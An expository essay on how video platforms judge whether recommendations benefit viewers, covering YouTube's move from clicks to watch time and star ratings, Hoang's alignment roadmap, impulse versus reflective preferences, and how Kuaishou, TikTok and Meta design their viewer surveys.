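# Estimating whether a video recommendation was good for the viewer: surveys, comments, follow-up browsing and the risk of optimising engagement

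## What a video platform can observe and what it wants to know

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user and in what order. On a video platform, it often does this without the user typing anything. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on aligning such systems with people's interests, describe the task as helping someone choose from a very large number of items, usually by narrowing them to a small set. They count the YouTube homepage, the Facebook news feed and Netflix among the central examples, and search engines as a less central one because users type in what they want.

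In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described the company's system. YouTube's recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video, and YouTube says people watch more through them than through channel subscriptions or searches.

The platform records what people click, how long they watch, what comments they write and sometimes what they look up afterwards. It does not record whether a video benefited them. Benefit here means what the recommendation did for the viewer's interests, whether or not the viewer reports it. It is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and the platform has to infer it from several imperfect proxies, or measurable signals that stand in for it.

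### How a video recommender works

YouTube's post says that the system follows no set formula, but the post does not describe the system's internal stages. The general design of large video recommenders is well known, though, and usually has three steps.

The first is candidate selection. YouTube said in 2021 that it had billions of videos, far too many for a large model to examine each time someone opens the homepage, so a method that needs less computation first picks out a few hundred or a few thousand. One common method gives every viewer and every video a list of numbers, set so that a viewer's list is close to the lists of videos that similar people watched. It then selects the videos whose lists are closest to the viewer's. In Goodrow's example, if people who like the same tennis videos as a viewer also enjoy jazz, the system may offer that viewer jazz even if they have never played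 a jazz video. If this step misses a video, the viewer won't be shown it, even if it would have been good for them.

For each candidate, a larger model then predicts whether this particular viewer will click, how many minutes she will watch, whether she will press "like", and whether she would rate the video highly if the platform asked her. The model learns to make these predictions from logs that pair past recommendations with what viewers did next.

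The last step turns the predictions into a single number. In its simplest form the score of video *v* for viewer *u* is a weighted sum,

score(u, v) = w₁·p₁(u, v) + w₂·p₂(u, v) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, v),

where each *p* is one predicted behaviour and each *w* is the weight that the designers give it. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list.

Suppose a man with a sore back opens the homepage, and the recommender has narrowed its choice to two videos. In one, the presenter promises that three stretches cure back pain. In the other, a physiotherapist explains when stretching helps and when to see a doctor. The numbers in the table are all illustrative.

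| | Three stretches | Physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected minutes watched | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a high survey rating | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score with weights 1, 2 and 0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Score with weights 1, 2 and 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The stretches score much higher when the survey rating has no weight, but the order reverses once that weight passes about 4.3. More viewing data would improve the predictions, but it would not settle whether the weight should be 4 or 5, because that depends on what the designers want the ranking to achieve.

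The weights can differ from viewer to viewer, which may be what the remark about having no set formula means. YouTube gives the example of a person who shares every video, even those he rates one or two stars. The system learns to give his shares less weight.

### Implicit and explicit signals

Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as watching to the end, skipping after four seconds or clicking on the next video. Explicit signals are judgements that the viewer means to give, such as a like, a dislike or an answer to a survey. A guide from YouTube also lists several controls as explicit signals, including removing an unwanted recommendation and deleting a video from one's watch history.

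Implicit signals are plentiful because every visit produces some, but they are hard to interpret. Eight minutes of watch time can mean that the viewer was absorbed or that the video was playing on a phone left on a table. Tubefilter (2021), a trade publication on online video, reported from a question-and-answer session with creators that YouTube's systems count some people as satisfied even though they watch only small parts of videos. The system may therefore give more weight to total watch time for one viewer and to retention (how much of the video the viewer stays for) for another.

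Explicit signals are closer to a judgement, but few people give them, and they can also be ambiguous. Someone who deletes a video from their history may have disliked it, or may have liked it but share the computer with family. Sharing falls somewhere in between, because people share both videos they admire and videos they want to mock.

### Engagement, satisfaction and benefit

Suppose the man with the sore back clicks on the video of three stretches, watches ten of its twelve minutes and presses "like". These actions are engagement, meaning observable use of the platform. Asked the next morning, he gives the video five stars, which indicates satisfaction, his own judgement that it was worth watching. Whether the video benefited him depends on what happens to his back, what he now believes about backs, and what he would otherwise have done with the ten minutes. If the stretches do nothing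 and he puts off seeing a doctor for two months, the recommendation harmed him, even though the platform recorded a long watch time, a like and a five-star rating.

He might instead click on the physiotherapist's video, hear within ninety seconds that back pain with numbness needs prompt medical attention, close the video, alarmed, and make a phone call. The log would show a short view and no like, and he might give the video two stars for being unpleasant, even though it may have been the most useful thing the platform showed him all year.

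Published work does not always distinguish between these quantities. *MTRec* (2025) describes a method for aligning a recommender with users' preferences through what it calls mental reward models. The method was tested on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, where the existing model learned only from whether people clicked. *MTRec* correctly notes that a click need not mean satisfaction afterwards, and adds a term to the training objective to correct for this. Average viewing time rose by about 7% against the baseline, and *MTRec* presents this as evidence of better recommendations. But viewing time is itself a measure of engagement, so the increase is compatible with greater satisfaction but does not establish it.

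### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube has faced this problem publicly. When work on its recommender began in 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone one large "Trending" page, but few people watched the videos on it. YouTube then introduced personal recommendations and used clicks as a main signal, reasonably assuming that people don't click on videos they don't want to watch.

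By 2011 the company had noticed that a click does not even establish that someone watched the video. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer searching for highlights of that year's Wimbledon. The title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but the video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer clicks again, gets another fan talking, and continues until they find a video with the tennis. A system that counts clicks records each of these videos as a success, while one that counts minutes records a few seconds for each fan's video and twenty minutes for the highlights.

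YouTube added watch time to the system in 2012 and reports that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought the remaining views were worth more to people. That is plausible. If misleading thumbnails had been producing many short, disappointing views, a better ranking would remove those views. But a shift towards longer videos could also lower the number of views, whether or not viewers were better off. The post gives no figures that would distinguish between the two explanations.

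Watch time then proved insufficient too. Goodrow describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking, and says the company did not want viewers to regret the time they spent. Watch time does not distinguish between an hour of one and an hour of the other. YouTube therefore began asking viewers for star ratings and counting only the time spent on highly rated videos as "valued watchtime".

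YouTube has in effect concluded that a viewer's approval is sometimes poor evidence of what a video is worth. Someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube says it still does not want to recommend such videos. For news and information, it relies on human evaluators to judge how accurate and trustworthy a video is. Their judgements train classifiers, whose results can override clicks, watch time and star ratings combined.

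These aims do not always conflict. YouTube says that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. The increase is small, self-reported and limited to one category of video, but it is evidence against the assumption that every improvement in quality reduces engagement.

### What "robustly beneficial" means

Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi subtitled their 2019 French book, *Le fabuleux chantier*, "making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". Hoang is a mathematician who also runs a science channel on YouTube, and El Mhamdi studies how groups and machines process information reliably. Polytechnique Insights gives the book's English title as *The Fabulous Endeavor: Robustly Beneficial Information*.

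"Beneficial" refers to effects, so a satisfied viewer is not enough. "Robustly" means that the effects stay good when the data are biased or under attack, when the system's model of the world is wrong, and when people disagree about values. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018, later revised) gives the fullest statement of these difficulties. It is about making the objectives of AI systems match human preferences, and recommender systems are a recurring example.

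Hoang describes the environment of such a system as "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for networks in which some participants send false or malicious messages. An attacker can feed a learning system wrongly labelled examples, which researchers call poisoning, or alter an item imperceptibly so that a classifier mistakes it for something else. Ordinary commercial behaviour also causes problems. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang points out that creators respond to any small change in a recommender by adjusting what they make, much as website owners adjust their pages to suit search engines. The viewer's circumstances matter too, since a video that is harmless to most people may be indefensible to recommend to someone in despair.

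Using the median rating instead of the mean gives some protection against false ratings. Suppose five honest viewers rate a video 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and its maker buys two ratings of 5. The mean rises from 2.2 to 3.0, while the median stays at 2. Hoang recommends medians and similar statistics for this reason when a system has to combine reports from many sources. They protect against false reports only while those reports are a minority.

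In the same comments, len.hoang.lnh judges that a near-perfect recommender is far out of technical reach, but that many small changes could make existing recommenders much more robustly beneficial.

### Hoang's five-part roadmap, applied to one recommendation

The roadmap starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a state of the world, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. For a recommender, the action is to show a video. The reward is the difficult part, and Hoang divides the work of computing and using it into five parts, which he calls Erin, Dave, Charlie, Bob and Alice. They need not be separate programs.

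Data collection (Erin) comes first. For the man with the sore back, the data include his ten minutes of viewing, his like and his five stars. None of this is information about backs, so a serious attempt to judge whether the video was good for him would also need reliable medical information about the stretches and, if he consents, some sign of how he fared. Hoang would have the system seek out better data instead of relying on what the internet supplies, and would use cryptographic methods to keep records traceable. He also warns that such collection threatens privacy, which is a real objection when the missing data concern someone's health.

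The world model (Dave) infers from the data what probably happened. Hoang's tool here is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory T once the data D are in:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / P(D).

Let T be "the stretches helped", with a probability of 0.3 before any data arrive. The next day the man plays the video again. Suppose that 60% of people the stretches helped would replay it, and so would 30% of those they didn't help, because they still hurt and want to try again. The probability that the stretches helped rises to 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. (These figures, and those below, are illustrative.) The replay is only weak evidence, because disappointed viewers also replay the video. The model should also allow for the possibility that the data are false, for example because the account belongs to a bot.

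Desirability (Charlie) assigns a value to each possible state of the world. For example, relief might be worth +1, and a useless video followed by a delayed visit to the doctor might be worth −0.5. Hoang wants these values to reflect volition, what a person would want to want after reflection, and to be expressed as a spread of possible values instead of a single number. Where people disagree, he suggests using a quantile of their scores. The median would be the middle person's score, while a low quantile such as the tenth percentile would protect a minority that considers the outcome bad.

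Incentives (Bob) turn that spread into a reward. The obvious choice is the average, here 0.46 × 1 − 0.54 × 0.5, or about 0.19, which makes the recommendation mildly good. Hoang thinks this choice is almost certainly a mistake, because it may be easier for a program that maximises reward to corrupt the measurement than to improve the outcome, for instance by favouring videos that coax viewers into giving five stars. He proposes that the reward should also rise with the reliability of the data and of the inferences, so that the program gains from accurate measurement. He gives no formula, but a simple version would subtract half the standard deviation of the value, about 0.37 here. The reward then falls to −0.18, and the video is no longer worth showing.

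However, penalising uncertainty favours videos whose effects are easy to measure, such as a familiar comedy clip, over a lecture whose value appears five years later. Hoang acknowledges a related trade-off, since resources used to gain certainty cannot be used to do good directly, but he does not say how to balance the two.

Only the decision part (Alice) acts on the world, and candidate selection and ranking belong there. It chooses the video with the highest expected reward over time, discounting later rewards. It also has to explore, because nobody knows how a new video affects viewers until some of them have watched it. If the video promotes a cure for back pain, those first viewers bear the risk that the cure is harmful.

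Hoang says the roadmap has gaps and probably contains ideas that will turn out badly, and does not test any of it on a working recommender. The roadmap is most useful for locating what is missing. Platforms already have huge amounts of behavioural data and powerful systems for choosing videos. They are weaker at the steps in between, where they have to work out what happened to the viewer and whether it was good.

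Proxies are the usual way to fill that gap, and Hoang is sceptical of them. He cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it, and argues that indicators generally make very bad objectives. Yet he proposes estimating desirability by combining many proxies, so that the system does not depend too heavily on the faults of any one. The two positions are compatible if the proxies fail in different ways. They may not do so for the video about the three stretches, because a confident, well-made and false promise can raise watch time, likes and star ratings together.

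## Choosing what counts as a good recommendation

Before a platform can estimate whether a video was good for a viewer, its designers have to decide what "good" means. Suppose someone learning Spanish opens a video site at eleven at night, and the system can recommend either a compilation of cat clips or a lesson on the past tense. Which recommendation is better depends on the definition the designers choose.

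### Six possible targets

Enjoyment in the moment is the easiest target to measure, because the platform can ask for a rating as the video ends. The cat video will probably get a higher rating. That counts in its favour, because the viewer is tired and has good reason to want to laugh.

If the platform waits until the next day to ask whether the video was worth watching, she may answer differently. The mood has passed, and she knows what she gave up to watch it, perhaps an hour's sleep. She may rate the lesson higher if she has since used the past tense correctly. But waiting also loses information, because she may have forgotten the cat video, which doesn't mean she thought it was worthless.

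Absence of regret is a weaker requirement. The evidence would be the videos the viewer wishes she had not watched, or the gap between the time she meant to spend and the time she spent. A pleasant, forgettable video meets this requirement as easily as one that changes her career. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that someone who never visits a platform has no regrets about using it. A platform whose only goal was to minimise regret could therefore meet that goal by having no viewers.

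The designers can check whether a viewer learned something without relying on her opinion. For a lesson on the past tense, they could ask her a few questions before and after she watches it, and compare her progress with that of a similar learner who didn't watch. The test can show that a viewer who enjoyed a confident explanation and felt she understood it still gets the answers wrong, which her rating would not show. But learning is a poor target for comedy or music, and people can learn a lot that is of no use to them.

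Measuring progress on the viewer's own aims allows for that. If she has told the platform that she wants to pass a Spanish exam in June, it can judge its recommendations by whether she passes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "agency" for a user's control over parts of their life outside the recommender, and gives help with education and finding a job as examples. This target can also favour the cat videos if her aim tonight is to unwind. But exam results arrive months later and have many causes, so they are weak evidence about any one video.

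The last candidate is volition, what she would want to want after reflection. Hoang gives the example of someone who prefers to watch a cat video but would prefer to prefer mathematics videos. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. In their scheme, a guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. They argue that a recommender needs to know about meta-preferences because recommendations can change people's tastes. If a year of lessons leaves the woman with a love of Spanish cinema, the recommender can detect the new taste from her viewing, but it needs to know her meta-preference to tell whether she welcomes the change.

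A viewer's volition differs from their declared aim when they would reject the aim after thinking about it, as someone trying to reach a dangerously low weight might. Nobody can observe volition directly, so Hoang treats estimating it as mostly a problem of predicting the preferences of an alternative version of the viewer. The nearest available evidence is probably what the viewer says when calm and well informed.

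All six targets concern the viewer alone and leave out harm to other people.

### Enjoying something and feeling better off

The choice between these targets might not matter much if they usually led to the same recommendations. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

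In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and each was then recommended one of the other ten. The researchers assigned people to receive either the article the first model predicted they would most want to read, the article the second model predicted they would ideally want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. The figures below are average answers on a seven-point scale, except for those in the first row.

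| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the differences in ratings aren't due to only interested people reading it. People clicked more on articles from the model that predicted what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but felt less well off afterwards than with the other model's articles. A platform that ranked by clicks or enjoyment would have chosen the wrong model if it wanted people to feel their time was well spent. Both models still did better than random choice on every measure, so even predicting what people actually wanted helped them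 somewhat.

The participants answered straight after reading, and their answers may have changed by the next day. They may also have felt better off without being better off. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Some people may have said they gained from the finance tips because that seemed the respectable answer, and the experiment did not check whether anyone's finances improved.

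### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues offer an explanation of why people keep choosing things they don't value. They compare a platform to the host of a party who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

In their model, a viewer decides whether to watch another video either on impulse (system 1) or by reflection (system 2). If the video that has just played appealed to system 1, the viewer moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the viewer reflects on whether to stay, taking into account the risk that impulse will take over again later. Impulse can therefore keep someone watching, but the model uses only system 2's valuation to measure how much good the session did.

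A simplified example with illustrative figures shows why this matters. If a viewer continues after each video with probability *c*, she watches 1/(1 − *c*) videos on average. The net value of a video is what she thinks, on reflection, it was worth, minus the value of what she could have done with the time instead.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average number of videos | 2 | 10 |
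| Average net value per video | +1 | −0.2 |
| Net value of the session | +2 | −2 |

A platform that measures only watch time would choose Feed B over Feed A, because Feed B produces five times as much viewing, even though it leaves the viewer worse off than if she had never opened the site.

The full model separates the videos that she wants from those that she watches because she can't stop. After each video, she still wants more with probability *q*, and impulse keeps her watching with probability *p*, which the authors call the "moreishness" of the content. While she wants more, each video is worth *v* on average. Her time elsewhere is worth *W* per video. She then watches on average

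T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

videos, and the net value of the session is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wanted. The second covers the extra ones, which give her no benefit and each leave her worse off by *W*.

Let *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.5, so that she wants two videos in either feed. Feed A then has *v* = 2 and *p* = 0. Feed B could have *v* = 4 and *p* = 8/9, which gives two videos with a net value of +3 each, followed by eight at −1. B's videos are twice as valuable as A's while she wants them, but she still loses overall. If the platform asked her opinion after the second video, B would look like the better feed.

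The formulas apply to someone who has already opened the site. A viewer who can foresee the loss won't open Feed B, so Feed B produces more viewing only if she misjudges what will happen or is drawn in without choosing to open it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a video embedded in another site can draw her in this way.

Even a viewer with perfect foresight can lose out as a platform adjusts its feed. Suppose the designers start from Feed A and gradually raise only *p*. By the time *p* reaches two thirds, the average session has grown from two videos to four, and its net value has fallen from +2 to zero. If they raise *p* any further, she stops visiting, so the platform would see viewing rise steadily and then suddenly drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever designers can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the viewer with a net value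 of exactly zero.

A lively presenter may make a lesson both harder to stop watching and more useful, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* = 2 + 2*p*, increasing *p* from 0 to 0.5 makes the viewer watch one unwanted video per session but raises the session's net value from 2 to 3. In this case, a platform that removed all regret would make her worse off.

Watch time can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Someone may watch a long series of instructional videos because it takes her that long to find what she needs, when a short video would have been enough. The paper shows that maximising viewing comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Those conditions may roughly hold for a library of similar lectures, but it is hard to believe they hold for a site with billions of videos.

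Session length doesn't show which situation a platform is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also checking whether fewer people visit while those who do stay longer, or whether viewers leave as soon as the site suggests a break. Either would point to high moreishness. Their model leaves out habits, which could make people return to a feed that does them no good. Kleinberg and colleagues also chose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone else might treat the woman's enjoyment of the cats as her real preference and dismiss her later disapproval as guilt.

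### Why behaviour cannot settle what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on her viewing would show which description is right. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p* (unrelated to the moreishness above), which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and mistakes. An observer can't see *R* or *p* directly, only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*).

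For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose the woman always clicks on the cats. She may want to watch them and choose well, she may hate them and always choose the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preference and click out of habit. All three explanations predict her clicks equally well, so even a perfect record of her behaviour in every situation wouldn't distinguish between them.

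We can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simplest account of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the signs of both gives the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer. The absurd accounts are also about as simple as any account can be. A believable account has to describe many particular human biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer.

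People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. Any system that infers preferences from behaviour needs such assumptions too.

Platforms usually assume that people choose what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues say this assumption is everywhere in how platforms model their users. A milder version allows for random error by assuming that a person chooses option *i* with probability proportional to e^u(i), where u(i) is its value to her. If she clicks on a cat video over a lesson nine times out of ten, the model infers that the cat video is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her.

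This works if her mistakes are random and cancel out. If she gives in to the cat videos every night and regrets it every morning, more data will only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect such repeated mistakes. It argues that behavioural signals, especially when there are very many of them, mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions.

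Platforms also make exceptions to revealed preference. When YouTube began to count only the time spent on highly rated videos, it in effect assumed that ratings correct for mistakes in what viewers choose to watch. When it let evaluators' judgements of accuracy override those ratings for news, it assumed that viewers' ratings can be wrong too. Both assumptions are reasonable, but YouTube had to choose them, and its behavioural data could not have shown that they were right.

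### The charge of paternalism

If the designers have to decide which of a viewer's choices are mistakes, she can reasonably ask what gives them the right. The objection is strongest against volition, because a company could overrule what she wants by claiming that a hypothetical, wiser version of her would want something else.

Hoang goes further than most in that direction. He suggests that systems might consider the volitions of much more thoughtful versions of ourselves, and cites past changes in attitudes to slavery and homosexuality as a reason to expect some of today's views to look wrong later. He accepts that people may find some of these volitions repellent. But if the theory predicts that a viewer will object, her objection no longer counts as evidence that the estimate is wrong. A platform that had misjudged her, or had put its own interests first, could also dismiss her complaint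 as expected.

A defender of volition can answer that following clicks isn't neutral either, since it favours impulse over reflection. Recommender systems are usually justified on the grounds that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) questions this justification and argues that such systems lack a coherent normative foundation. The weakness of the justification gives designers a reason to look beyond clicks, but it doesn't entitle them to substitute their own view of a good life, so the more useful replies try to let viewers decide.

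One option is to ask people what they want. Hoang suggests that the preferences people state may reflect their volitions better than those a system infers from their actions. Asking can also avoid imposing a single standard on everyone. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the model predicted each participant's own ideal, so nobody had to decide that personal finance is better than gossip. But *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that people often can't explain their preferences. They know, for example, that they would rather have nachos, but not how they decided. The paper proposes using stated preferences alongside other signals, such as search queries and how quickly people interact with content. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

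Another reply is to give viewers controls, such as a choice of topics or a "not interested" button. These respect the viewer's authority only if they work. Stray and colleagues report that controls that change nothing can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects of working controls. A viewer's satisfaction with a button is therefore weak evidence that it gives her control. Many people also never use the controls, or forget about them while scrolling.

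In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to deal with this by helping people reflect as they watch. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets viewers write down what they want to see more of or avoid. It asks about particular videos in the feed and suggests new preferences when a viewer's behaviour hints at a conflict, such as disliking a video game clip after watching several. It acts on the answers by simulating viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm and by adding or removing videos itself.

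In a ten-day trial, eight people used the full system, and seven used a version that relied on them to revise their preferences and ask for changes to the feed. With the full system, 49.3% of the feed matched what people had said they wanted more of, against 20.3% in the other group. People using the full system revised their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one revision in total. The amount of unwanted content people saw did not differ significantly between the groups.

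Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive because the sample was small and came from a university. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. The full system steered YouTube's algorithm far more often and inserted videos directly, and its feeds matched people's preferences well from the start, so much of the gain probably came from automation. Participants mostly wrote about topics, such as New York restaurants, and seldom about their habits on the site, including compulsive use. Even so, viewers wrote their own standard for a good recommendation and could change it, which answers much of the objection that the system is paternalistic.

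Asking viewers to reflect on what they want doesn't settle every case, because a person can ask for something that harms her. Stray and colleagues consider a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, where research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people with that condition. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, override her stated wish to see them, and leave the question open. Asking her to reflect might only lead her to request more of these videos. If the platform does refuse, it has a better reason than a guess about what she would want if she were wiser, since it can point to evidence of harm that she and others can examine. That would justify withholding the dieting videos from her, but not replacing another viewer's cat videos with grammar lessons.

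## Asking viewers, and correcting for who answers

The simplest way to learn whether a viewer thought a video was good is to ask. According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It then asks those who gave one or two stars why they gave such a low rating, and those who gave four or five what they liked, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

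A video needs at least four stars to count towards YouTube's "valued watchtime". For the videos that a viewer has rated, we can write this measure as

valued watchtime = Σ tᵢ · [ratingᵢ ≥ 4],

where tᵢ is the number of minutes she spent on video *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if she gave it four or five stars and 0 otherwise. Suppose she spends 40 minutes on a film review that she gives three stars, and 5 minutes on a recipe that she gives five. Her watch time is 45 minutes, but her valued watchtime is only 5. (These figures are illustrative.) The measure removes time that she thought poorly spent. It still favours length among the videos she liked, so a twenty-minute explanation counts ten times as much as a two-minute one that taught her the same thing and earned the same five stars.

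### What to ask, and when

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen during playback. They can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", and the video keeps playing (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

A single tap takes little effort, but it doesn't explain the viewer's answer. If she taps "Dissatisfied", Kuaishou can't tell whether she found the video dull, offensive or false. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok asks for reasons. One of its surveys asks whether the user liked the video, and another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Only users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" to the suitability question see a second screen, which offers a list of reasons, including sexual, hateful,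 violent and uninteresting content.

Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds of the video or half of it. The second condition matters only for videos shorter than 14 seconds, and for a ten-minute lesson seven seconds are enough. Li and colleagues want the answers to reflect a meaningful viewing experience, but the rule also means that people who swipe away after three seconds never get the question. Suppose that the platform recommends a video to 100 people, that 60 of them leave at once, and that 30 of the other 40 are satisfied. If all 40 answer, the survey reports 75% satisfaction, although the recommendation pleased only 30 people in 100. (These figures are illustrative too.)

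At Meta, which owns Facebook, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead showed surveys at random after recommendations, including ones the viewer had skipped. In their paper, *Retentive Relevance*, a playable thumbnail appeared above the question as a reminder. A viewer who skipped a video after two seconds can still say whether it was a good recommendation for her, even if she can't say much about the video itself, and a platform needs that answer to improve its recommendations.

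Both companies ask during the video or straight afterwards, so viewers don't have to remember it later. But that is too early for some judgements. The man with the sore back would rate the three stretches before he could know whether they had worked.

The wording of a survey question matters as much as its timing. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They tested whether each answer helped a model predict if the person would return to watch videos the next day. The model already included the person's activity on the day of the survey and over the previous 28 days.

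| What the question asked | Answers | Accuracy in predicting return |
|---|---|---|
| No survey question | – | 78.0% |
| How likely the viewer was to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the viewer's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer it, which is fair if the aim is to predict who comes back, but coming back is engagement. A viewer caught in the moreish feed that Kleinberg and colleagues describe could truthfully say she was very likely to return to it. The question about whether the video was worth her time is closer to her own judgement of value, but a company that chose its survey by how well the answers predict return would drop that question. Bakhshi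 and colleagues say their results cover short-term return and don't establish longer-run value for users.

Answers about returning and answers about time well spent do overlap, with a correlation of 0.63 across the whole sample. The correlation averaged 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, but only 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion, so the choice of question probably matters more for the last three.

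A five-point scale records more detail than a three-point one, but the companies tend to discard the extra detail when they build their models, and they disagree about what a middling answer means. YouTube leaves three-star videos out of valued watchtime, in effect grouping them with one- and two-star videos. TikTok's model predicts dislike, so it groups "neither like nor dislike" with "like". Bakhshi and colleagues left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the predictions worse. Kuaishou's "Uncertain" is for people who can't judge, so someone who is sure that a video was mediocre has no suitable answer.

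### From a few answers to every view

Kuaishou attaches its question to about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those questions. Multiplying the two gives

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

so the company gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. A video with 50,000 views would typically have fewer than five answers.

Li and colleagues say they show few questionnaires on Kuaishou because each one interrupts the viewer. Even short surveys can get few answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, whose designers cut their weekly surveys to a single question per topic. Very few readers took part, and the designers were considering offering an incentive.

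Platforms therefore train a model to predict the answer that a viewer would have given. Each answered survey serves as one training example. The inputs describe the viewer, the video and the occasion, for instance her favourite topics, the video's popularity and the time of day. The output is the probability of a favourable answer. Because the platform has those inputs for every view, it can also make a prediction for the 9,999 views in 10,000 that have no answer. It could then estimate the valued watchtime of an unrated video as

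tᵢ · P(ratingᵢ ≥ 4 | xᵢ),

where xᵢ stands for the inputs. YouTube says that it predicts survey responses for everyone in this way, though its post gives no formula. Kuaishou trains its ranking model on the answers directly. An unanswered survey has to stay out of the training data, because silence isn't a complaint. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, follow this rule in their model for YouTube Shorts, which uses survey answers as one signal among several.

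Facebook Reels shows how much such a model can add. *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback* (Lv, Hogg and colleagues, 2025) was presented at RecSys, the main research conference on recommender systems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the design and results. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, and reduces them to two classes, match or no match. A small model predicts the class from the main ranking model's existing predictions and other information about the viewer and the video. Meta compared this model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to identify people's interests.

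| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of actual matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the videos a match. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

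Meta then tested the model's score as one input to the ranking in an experiment with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are good evidence that the model found videos that people say match their interests, but they don't measure whether the platform should have served a given interest, such as extreme dieting.

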